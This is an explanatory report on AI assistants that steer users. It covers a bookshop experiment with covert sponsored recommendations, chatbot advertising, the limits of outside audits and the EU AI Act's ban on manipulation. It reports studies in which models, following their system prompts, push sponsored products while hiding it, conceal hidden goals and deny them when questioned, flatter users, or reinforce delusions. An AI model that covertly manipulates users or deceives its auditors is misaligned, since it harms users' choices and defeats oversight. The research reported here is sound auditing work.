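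Ordinary conversations also have smaller effects than those in which a model has instructions to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, without telling the models to take a side. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views. The average shifts were modest but clearly larger than in the control group, so a chatbot has some influence even when it isn't told to take a side.

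Those shifts tended to go in the same direction as in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the subject in small groups. This is mildly reassuring, although the chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together as the polls had. The shifts also did not differ overall between the models, which included Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Pradhan and colleagues found large differences in how newer versions of these models give advice, so either the versions differ or slanted text doesn't always sway the reader. Either way, a model's accidental leanings probably matter much less than a deliberate instruction.

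How far an assistant shifts opinion among all its users depends heavily on how many of them discuss the subject with it. As a rough calculation, suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and 5 per cent of them discuss the minimum wage with it at the length Chen and colleagues tested. If the operator has told it to oppose a rise, and it gains 13.6 percentage points among those 500,000 people, about 68,000 change sides. If 40 per cent of the effect lasts a month, about 27,000 are still on the new side, or 0.27 per cent of all users. This could matter in a very close vote, but it is far less than the 13.6 points in the experiment. The operator could reach more people by having the assistant bring up the minimum wage unprompted, but users would be more likely to notice, as they did when Grok started mentioning South Africa in answers about baseball.

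## Shopping recommendations with hidden sponsors

When a chatbot changes someone's opinion of a tax, researchers can't easily tell how much of the change came from good arguments, and they usually have to rely on what people say about their own views. With purchases, they can avoid both problems by picking at random which products an assistant promotes, so that the promoted products are on average no better than the rest, and then watching what people choose. If one product in five is promoted and the assistant has no influence, people should choose promoted products about 20 per cent of the time.

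### An online bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, set up a shop of this kind for 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

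- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot offered five books that matched the person's request. It put the sponsored one first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion:** the system prompt told the chatbot to push the sponsored book strongly and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
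- **Subtle persuasion:** the prompt told the chatbot to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, and to describe all the books at similar length.

In the four chat versions, the researchers also picked the model at random from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
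|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured detection accuracy by asking people, after they had shopped, whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books that the system had seemed to favour, and their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. In the persuasion version, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias, and an average of 80.1 per cent of the books they ticked were sponsored, which gives the overall average of 17.9 per cent. The scores are low mainly because most people noticed no bias.

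About one person in nine reported bias even when the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and they were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books. The 14.6 per cent rate of reported bias in the subtle version is therefore barely above the background level of suspicion.

### Wording, labels and concealment

Putting a sponsored book first had little effect. The result for search placement was statistically indistinguishable from the 20 per cent expected by chance, and the extra 4.4 percentage points for chat placement could also be due to chance. Telling the model to argue for the book added another 34.4 points, with no clear differences between the five models. The placement and persuasion versions of the chatbot listed the recommendations in the same order, so an inspector who checked only the order could not have told them apart.

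In the persuasion version, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They nearly always praised it in glowing terms and often explained why it suited the reader. Outright lies were rare. The models also added warnings to their descriptions of the other books, or made those books sound dull. These two tactics predicted whether someone chose the sponsored book better than any kind of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models picked their tactics to suit each conversation. But it could help explain why so few people noticed, since shoppers can recognise praise as a sales pitch but are less likely to realise that a dull description of another book is part of it.

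The label and warning reduced the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants. Even with a 15-point reduction, nearly half of the shoppers would still have chosen a sponsored book.

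The detection question asked about bias, and someone who saw the label might reasonably have thought that open promotion didn't count. The detection score of 35.1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of people missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to what the chatbot told them. The models sometimes made the label harder to apply by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. Warnings about slanted writing assistants failed in much the same way.

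The operator lost much of its influence by hiding its intent more thoroughly. The persuasion version gained 34.4 points over chat placement, but the subtle version gained only 13.8, about 60 per cent less, because it instructed the models to avoid suspicion. The models toned down their writing in response. They gave the sponsored book only 29 extra words, tailored their praise to the reader less often and described the other books more fully.

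Users detected the subtle version less often, but it also influenced their choices less, by about the same proportion. The persuasion version produced 2.4 points of extra sponsored choices for each point it added to detection accuracy, and the subtle version produced 2.3. The instruction seems to have made the chatbot less pushy without making a given amount of influence harder to spot. An operator might do better by training a model on both sales and complaints than these models did with only a prompt. But that may be unnecessary, since the ordinary persuasion version also kept the sponsor secret, and more than three-quarters of its users reported no bias.

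### What people did when they found out

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear differences between the versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points after search placement, 3.2 after chat placement and about 5 in each of the three persuasion versions. In the unlabelled persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now gave it up, while 5 people switched from the $1 to the book.

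Most people stood by their choice, but this test is too weak to establish Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the models had created real conviction. Most participants preferred a dollar to their book from the start, so they probably didn't care much which book they had picked. Nobody could swap their book for a different one, which a shopper who felt misled would most likely want to do. And nearly 40 per cent of the persuasion group had not chosen a sponsored book, so they had less to regret.

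People who had seen the labels gave up their books about as often as those who had not. If the labels had made the persuasion clear to them, the explanation afterwards should have surprised them less, and they should have given up their books less often.

The harm in this shop was probably small, because all the books came from lists of readers' favourites and the software had matched them to the person's request. The same tactics would do far more harm in the sale of a pension fund that could cost the customer £116,000 in fees. But people might take more care over a pension, and they could look it up elsewhere, whereas the researchers had asked participants not to search the web for the books.

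### Weaker instructions and an earlier experiment

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) had tested the idea earlier with only two products and an imaginary purchase. A GPT-4 assistant, instructed not to lie, asked people about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one product. About 36 per cent of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. That figure compares pushes in opposite directions, so if both were equally strong, each shifted choices by about 18 percentage points relative to a neutral assistant, compared with 34 points in the bookshop's persuasion version and 14 in its subtle one.

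In this experiment, 61 per cent of participants noticed the steering, far more than in the bookshop. With only two products, it is easier to see which one the assistant favours. Werner and colleagues also asked whether the assistant was trying to influence the choice, and more people may have said yes to that than would have to a question about bias. The effect was weaker among people who noticed the steering, but still clear.

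Operators may also get results by only hinting at what they want. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a mild suggestion to favour a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. According to the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. But under the bookshop's much firmer instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 promoted sponsored books about as effectively as the other models. A model's reluctance may therefore protect users from mild suggestions but not from firm instructions.

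Users can sometimes protect themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test and found that a short request for one defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Seeing the two prices side by side makes the difference obvious. A table would help less with books, since the reasons for enjoying a novel are hard to compare that way.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

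By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT's advertising works differently from the persuasive bookshop. According to the company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free and Go plans may see advertisements, which are labelled and separate from the answer. The Plus and Pro plans have none, and people on the Free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI picks advertisements using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier advertisements. It says it keeps them away from health, mental health and politics, does not show conversations to advertisers, and does not let advertising influence ChatGPT's answers.

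ChatGPT's advertising business began in February 2026. By the end of August its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026), ten times the figure for the early pilot. By 21 October it covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). OpenAI has also announced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

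EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertising software chooses an advertisement. The software turns the conversation into search queries for possible matches, and a language model reads the chat and selects candidates. Both steps run separately from the system that writes the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) adds that the candidates then compete in a second-price auction that accounts for relevance. Suppose a tent maker bids $2 a click and has a relevance score of 0.5, while a campsite bids $1.20 and scores 0.9. Such an auction usually multiplies each bid by its relevance score, so the campsite wins by 1.08 to 1.00 and pays about $1.11 a click, just enough to match the tent maker's score.

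Other companies had made different choices by May 2026, according to the same paper. Google could place ads above, below and in some countries inside its AI Overviews, while Microsoft kept paid ads separate from the ordinary response. Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads and unrequested product placements, and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reported that early in 2026 Google had denied that it planned to put ads in its Gemini app.

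### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders can measure how often ChatGPT shows advertisements. The marketing company Evertune sent ChatGPT more than 401,000 prompts in May and June 2026 and found an advertisement in one out of eight responses (Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). In March, the magazine Wired saw advertisements after about a fifth of 500 questions, according to LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026). The rates may differ because the testers asked about different subjects. In Wired's test, travel questions drew the most advertisements.

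Outsiders can also watch what data leaves a user's browser. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan and Vekaria, 2026) did this for 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Three of the 17 passed on readable pieces of the conversation.

None of this tests OpenAI's most important promise, that advertising doesn't affect the answers. Running the ads on separate software makes the promise easier to keep, but the evidence that the software is separate is OpenAI's own description. OpenAI is planning trials in which two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, will check whether advertisements appear next to suitable conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). Those checks are meant to protect advertisers' brands and don't test whether the answers are impartial.

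### The case for advertising and the case against it

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for free access. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company says it wants more people to benefit from AI without having to pay, and that advertisements can help small businesses find customers. This is a serious argument, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week and many of them could not afford a subscription. OpenAI also says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. It has a commercial reason to do so, since users might leave if they discovered that advertisers were shaping the answers.

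The bookshop experiment partly supports OpenAI's decision to place labelled advertisements below independent answers. Prominent placement hardly changed what people bought when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so these advertisements should have much less influence than an answer that argues for the product. However, the bookshop picked its sponsored books at random, whereas advertisers choose whom to reach and OpenAI matches advertisements to users' interests. ChatGPT's advertisements may therefore increase sales more than prominent placement did in the experiment.

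OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the advertising. Participants in the bookshop study were just as satisfied with the persuasive chatbot as with the neutral one, so one would expect users to be satisfied whether or not a company keeps its promise.

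Critics doubt that the promise will survive the pressure to make money. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from NYU's Stern School of Business, argues that users cannot check whether a company has subtly adjusted its model to favour a product. It also asks how software can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. A company could also bias its answers without deciding to. *TourMart* (2026), a paper about travel assistants, points out that companies commonly compare two versions of a message by counting bookings. A message that helps a traveller find a better hotel can produce as many bookings as one that persuades them to take a worse hotel with a higher commission. A company that always keeps the version with more bookings is careless in Klenk's sense.

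Advertisements themselves may also become more persuasive. In January, OpenAI suggested that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before deciding whether to buy. The conversation would presumably be labelled, but 55.5 per cent of people chose a sponsored book in the labelled version of the bookshop. OpenAI could keep its promise about ChatGPT's ordinary answers and still sell advertisers this kind of influence.

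The promise also doesn't cover assistants that shops run themselves. Amazon, Walmart and eBay all have or are building one, and a shop earns more from some products than from others. The persuasive bookshop is more like these assistants than like ChatGPT, because the company that writes the recommendation also profits from the sale.

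## Why users cannot audit a model someone else runs

Users who suspect that an assistant favours certain products or has a political slant can test it only by asking it questions and reading the answers. Even a patient user will rarely be able to confirm or rule out a bias this way. Most people in the writing and shopping experiments noticed nothing, so they would have had no reason to test the assistant.

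### The missing comparison

Suppose an assistant answers a question about the minimum wage with three risks and one benefit. To tell whether the operator slanted the answer, the user would need to see what the same model would have written without the operator's influence. Researchers usually arrange such a comparison. Tsirtsis and colleagues could delete one line from X's published instructions and run "Explain this post" again, and the bookshop study included a neutral chatbot as well as persuasive ones. Users of ChatGPT or Gemini cannot make this comparison because they see only the operator's version.

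Users can check a chatbot's answer against a rival company's chatbot or their own knowledge, but neither check works well. The rival may have the same bias, because models from different developers share many opinions. If the two chatbots disagree, the user still can't tell which one is biased, or whether both are. Users' own knowledge is often little help because people mostly ask about things they don't know.

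Researchers can build part of the comparison with simulated users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), language models simulate users with different ages and political views, so researchers can test how the software would have treated someone if they had been older. This is a good way to find unequal treatment, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that the operator applies to everybody, because all the simulated users would get the same slant.

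### How many answers a test needs

Even if the user had an untilted copy of the model, one answer from each version would prove little, because the software picks its words partly at random. The user would have to collect many answers, sort them and compare the totals. Suppose the untilted model favours a higher minimum wage in half of its answers, and the operator's version does so in 52 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of answers the user needs from each version:

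*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.52. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the versions don't differ (5 per cent significance). The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 per cent power). The result is 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 answers from each version. Larger tilts need far fewer:

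| Share of answers in favour, untilted | Share in favour, tilted | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 50% | 60% | 380 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |

At ten questions a day, a user would need more than two and a half years to collect 9,800 answers. A fair test of the model's economic views needs many different questions, because repeating one shows only how the model answers that one. A user who tests 20 subjects at the 5 per cent significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the model has no tilt.

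Heavy-handed steering is easier to detect. In the persuasion version of the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues found superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Someone who knew which books had sponsors could have noticed this in a handful of conversations. The subtle version was harder to catch. For example, the models gave dull descriptions to unsponsored books 42 points more often than to sponsored ones, but only 8 points more often when told to be subtle.

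### Different answers for different users

Users could pool the answers they receive to get a larger sample, but an assistant may treat each user differently. Audits of traditional search engines found fairly little personalisation, so one tester's results were a reasonable guide to everyone else's. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that AI agents respond much more to information about a user, for instance by citing sources that match the user's political party. It adds that people often don't know how much these systems have stored about them.

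Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the same models through the companies' programming interfaces, where the models had no memory of any user. When asked to recommend companies, the models without memory named Tesla 93 per cent of the time and Patagonia 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent in users' own accounts. An auditor who tested only the models without memory would have greatly overestimated how often users saw these companies recommended.

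Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, since the public apps also have their own system prompts and other settings. Simulated users don't fully solve the problem either, because when the researchers gave the models a written profile of an imaginary user, the recommendations tended to vary even more than they did between real accounts.

Most personalisation is harmless, so a difference between two users' answers is weak evidence that the operator is steering either of them. The operator can also make a hidden bias appear only under certain conditions, so a tester who never meets those conditions will not find it.

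### Testing one version while the public uses another

Outside researchers mostly test models through programming interfaces because software can send thousands of questions that way. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, checked whether the results also hold for the public apps. They sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes, within seconds of each other, with personalisation switched off. On average, the models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the programming interface.

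The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy. The test uses posts by people asking whether they behaved badly, each paired with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer both times is probably just being agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test in the public app than through the programming interface, so a researcher who relied on the interface would have thought the model much less sycophantic than it was in the app.

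The researchers then tried to make the programming interface behave like the apps. Adding publicly circulated system prompts, which may have been incomplete or out of date, only reduced the average size of the gap (in either direction) from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close it either. The researchers couldn't confirm that the interface and the apps used exactly the same model, because the companies don't publish this.

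Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found similar differences when they asked two GPT models 50 health questions. GPT-5.3 invited the user to continue the conversation in 98 per cent of its answers in ChatGPT, but in 71 per cent through the programming interface. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 67 per cent in ChatGPT and 99 per cent through the interface. An auditor therefore can't measure the gap once and correct for it afterwards. The medical content of the answers differed much less.

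When Pu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 the same question twice by the same route, only 17 to 18 per cent of all the web pages cited in either answer appeared in both. So a user who sees one-sided links under an answer can't tell whether the operator prefers those sites or whether asking again would bring up different ones.

These studies support OpenAI's objection that Convovo's election test, run through the developer interface, didn't show what people see in ChatGPT. But any operator can cite them to make the same objection to almost any large outside test. Testing the public apps directly is slow, and the companies' terms of service may restrict the automation it requires. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, 9,800 answers would take about eight days of continuous questioning.

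### Models that change without notice

The operator may also change the model before the audit is finished. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds over 20 turns to a simulated user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They compared their October 2025 results with another project's results from August, which used the same 14 opening prompts and nominally the same version of GPT-5.

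In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. Fourteen conversations are too few for precise ratios, but such a large reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone still relying on the August results would have misjudged the model, and an operator could make it worse with just as little notice.

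Filters, system prompts and routine updates could explain all of these differences, so they are not evidence that a company has deliberately shown testers a better model than the public gets. A dishonest company could do this, though. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider might recognise test questions and treat them differently.

Researchers have made more progress on detecting whether a provider has secretly swapped one model for another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method designed for open-weight models, because testers can run a genuine copy themselves and compare its output with the provider's. A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), can detect a provider that substitutes another model in only a tenth of its answers, using a few hundred requests that cost a few cents.

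That is far fewer than the 9,800 answers needed to detect a two-point tilt, probably because a different model's wording differs throughout its answers, whereas a tilt may affect only the emphasis. But users can't compare ChatGPT with a genuine copy, because its weights are secret. A provider can also pass a test for swapped models by running the genuine model, even if that model has been slanted since its release.

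### Asking the model about itself

The simplest check is to ask the assistant whether it has instructions to favour anyone, but the reply comes from the same model, under the same system prompt, as the answer that made the user suspicious.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hidden goals in its system prompt and told it to keep them confidential. In one task, the user asked it to book flights for conference visitors, and the hidden instruction was to use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. When the researchers questioned the model afterwards, it never admitted to having a hidden goal.

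The researchers then trained the model on 770 short examples of answering questions, sometimes wrongly, and being honest about any mistake when asked. After this training, the model admitted its hidden goals almost every time, even though the examples didn't mention hidden goals, and it falsely confessed in no more than 1 per cent of cases. This is promising, but only someone who controls the model can train it this way, and an operator that is secretly selling flights has no reason to.

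A model may also be unable to describe itself accurately, even when nobody has told it to keep a secret. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests of tendencies such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. For example, they asked how often the model would abandon a correct answer on a particular subject when a user pushed back. They then compared each model's predictions with what it did.

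The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but it was just as high (0.28) when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general". Their predictions seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave, but little of how they differ from other assistants. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

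*Did you lie?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to the ordinary model and to a version trained to have a hidden objective. The answers were too unreliable for a real audit, and the modified version may not have been able to recognise its own objective. An assistant that denies favouring its operator may therefore be lying, mistaken or telling the truth, and the user has no good way to tell which.

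A leaked instruction, such as the one Grok was given about Musk and Trump, is much better evidence than a model's description of itself. But if a bias was trained into the model's weights, there may be no instruction to find.

### Detecting that something has changed

Users can get around the missing comparison to some extent by comparing a model with its own past answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, do this with a permutation test, a method that shuffles the data to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. They adapted it from a technique for detecting whether someone has copied a system prompt. It works like this:

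1. The auditor writes several open questions on a subject, such as what role government should play in reducing inequality.
2. The auditor asks the model each question several times and keeps the answers as a baseline.
3. Later, the auditor asks the same questions the same number of times.
4. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It averages the lists in each batch and measures how similar the two averages are.
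5. For each question, the software mixes the old and new answers together and splits them at random into two batches of the original size. It measures the similarity again and repeats this many times.
6. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits make the batches look as different as the real ones did, the auditor concludes that the model has changed.

The shuffling is easier to follow if each answer has a single score instead of an embedding. Suppose three old answers about the minimum wage score 4, 5 and 5 out of 10 for support, and three new ones score 7, 7 and 8. There are 20 ways to split six answers into two groups of three. Only the real split and its mirror image separate the scores this sharply, so the result is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 per cent, and the test does not detect a change. With four answers in each batch and the same clear separation, the result would be 2 ÷ 70, or about 3 per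 cent, and the auditor would conclude that something had changed.

To try out the test, Kröger and Barkett changed models' system prompts themselves. Some of the new prompts gave the model a religious outlook. Others told it to sympathise with a conspiracy theory without mentioning it, and the test questions didn't mention the theory either. For Grok 4, the researchers rewrote xAI's published prompt to reflect a conservative Christian worldview. In the controls, the prompt stayed the same.

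| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
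| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

These are very good results for a test that needs no access to the model's internals. Detecting the conspiracy prompts using general political questions is especially impressive. Grok's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 37 detections involve the same rewritten prompt. The changes were also fairly large. In one example, a neutral prompt produced a list of arguments about abortion, while a conservative Christian prompt produced a call to protect "the most vulnerable and defenseless among us". The experiment didn't establish how small a tilt the test can detect.

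The test detects change, though, not bias. A typo in the system prompt can trigger it, and GPT-5's improvement between August and October would have triggered it too. If an assistant searches the web, the day's news could also set off an alarm even though the operator has changed nothing. After any alarm, someone still has to read the answers and decide whether they have become more slanted, less slanted or just different.

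The baseline is an even bigger problem. If the operator had already biased the model when the auditor collected the first batch of answers, both batches would be biased and the test would not detect it. The auditor therefore needs answers from a time when the model was known to be fair. Few users have any, and those who start to worry about an assistant today can't go back and question last year's version.

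Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. Someone who runs the test every week at the 5 per cent level has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the operator never changes the model. A stricter threshold would reduce that chance, but the test would then need more answers to detect the same change. Kröger and Barkett changed only system prompts, so their results don't show how well the test would detect fine-tuning or a new choice of sources.

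### Searching for slanted answers

An auditor without a baseline has to recognise slanted answers by reading them. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well software can do this, using the covert influence they had produced in two small models. They divided it into ten kinds, which they call hidden intentions:

- deliberate vagueness
- false authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- insecure computer code
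- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
- personalisation that flatters the user's beliefs
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation

They collected answers to 400 prompts for each kind, and half of the answers contained the influence.

Simple classifiers relied too much on the topic. The researchers might train one on overcautious answers about pizza, for example, then test it on overcautious answers about plants. For several of the ten kinds, performance collapsed when the topic changed. Language models did better as judges, especially when they knew what to look for:

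| What the judge was told | GPT-5.4, missed | GPT-5.4, false alarms | o3, missed | o3, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind to look for | 18% | 11% | 22% | 10% |
| The definitions of all ten kinds | 18% | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Only to look for manipulation | 27% | 10% | 52% | 3% |

The last row matches the usual situation of a real auditor, who doesn't know which trick the operator is using. Some of the false alarms there may be correct detections, since an answer can contain a second kind of influence that the researchers hadn't labelled. But o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, missed more than half of the influenced answers, even though the researchers had deliberately made the influence obvious.

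These error rates might be tolerable if half of all answers were manipulative, as in the experiment. In a real product, the share is probably much lower, and false alarms then swamp the real cases. Srivastav and colleagues express this with a formula for precision, the share of flagged answers that really are manipulative:

*precision = (hit rate × π) ÷ (hit rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))*

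Here π is the share of all answers that are manipulative. Suppose GPT-5.4, told only to look for manipulation, reads 10,000 answers of which 100 are manipulative. It catches 73 of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,900, or 990. Of the 1,063 answers it flags, only about 7 per cent are manipulative. Its precision at other levels would be:

| Manipulative share of all answers | Precision |
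|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

If 1 per cent of answers are manipulative, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent for half of its flags to be correct.

With a large enough sample, an auditor could detect manipulation that raises the overall share of answers the judge flags, without identifying which answers were manipulated. In the same example, manipulation raises that share from 10 per cent to 10.63 per cent, and detecting the difference would take about 36,500 answers from each version of the model, according to the sample-size formula. The auditor would also need a clean version to compare with, which they don't have.

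An auditor can question the model and follow up on anything odd, instead of reading a fixed set of answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an AI investigator. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to them. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation. With the best additional tool, which got the model to continue text outside the usual chat format, it succeeded in 58 per cent.

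This result is encouraging because the investigator had no baseline and no information about what to look for. However, an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. The best tool also needs access that public chatbot users don't normally get. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better.

### What full access would add

Auditors with the power to demand full access could read the system prompt, the filters, the rules for choosing sources and the record of changes. If a shop had told its assistant to promote high-margin products, auditors could make the missing comparison by running the same model on the same questions, with the same customer's stored history and only that instruction removed. Without the limits of a public app, they could collect tens of thousands of answers and measure even a small bias. Internal messages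 and sales test results might show what the company knew and wanted.

A leaning in the weights would still be hard to find, because nobody can read billions of numbers as instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their investigator tools for examining the models' internal activity. On some of the easier models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it, the tools raised its average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations, and one tool reduced the overall success rate to 22 per cent. But the investigator didn't have the training data or the company's records, which might have revealed a deliberate leaning much faster.

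Even with full access, users would have no settled standard for an untilted answer. They could remove an instruction to see what it does, but the model would still have leanings from its training. Srivastav and colleagues point out that there is no agreed description of how a model free of manipulation would behave. On the minimum wage, for example, one model might give both sides equal space and another might follow the majority of published studies, and reasonable people could call either fair.

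Auditors also could not tell from the model alone whether it had changed anyone's mind. Software that looks for manipulative tactics is bad at predicting this, so auditors would still need to run experiments on people.

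## Laws, outside audits and models the user controls

EU officials, unlike users and researchers, can now order certain companies to open their AI systems for inspection. Officials could then run a model with and without a suspicious instruction and compare the answers. But much of the steering in the experiments so far is probably legal, so regulators couldn't punish it.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

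Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, list four conditions that must all hold:

1. A company sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. Developers and operators can therefore both break the ban.
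2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision so much that the person decides differently.
4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

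Manipulation can be illegal even if nobody intended it. The guidelines cover systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data, so a bank's assistant that learned frightening sales talk this way could break the law, even though this would not count as manipulation under most of the philosophers' definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes an exception for incidental effects if the company took suitable precautions.

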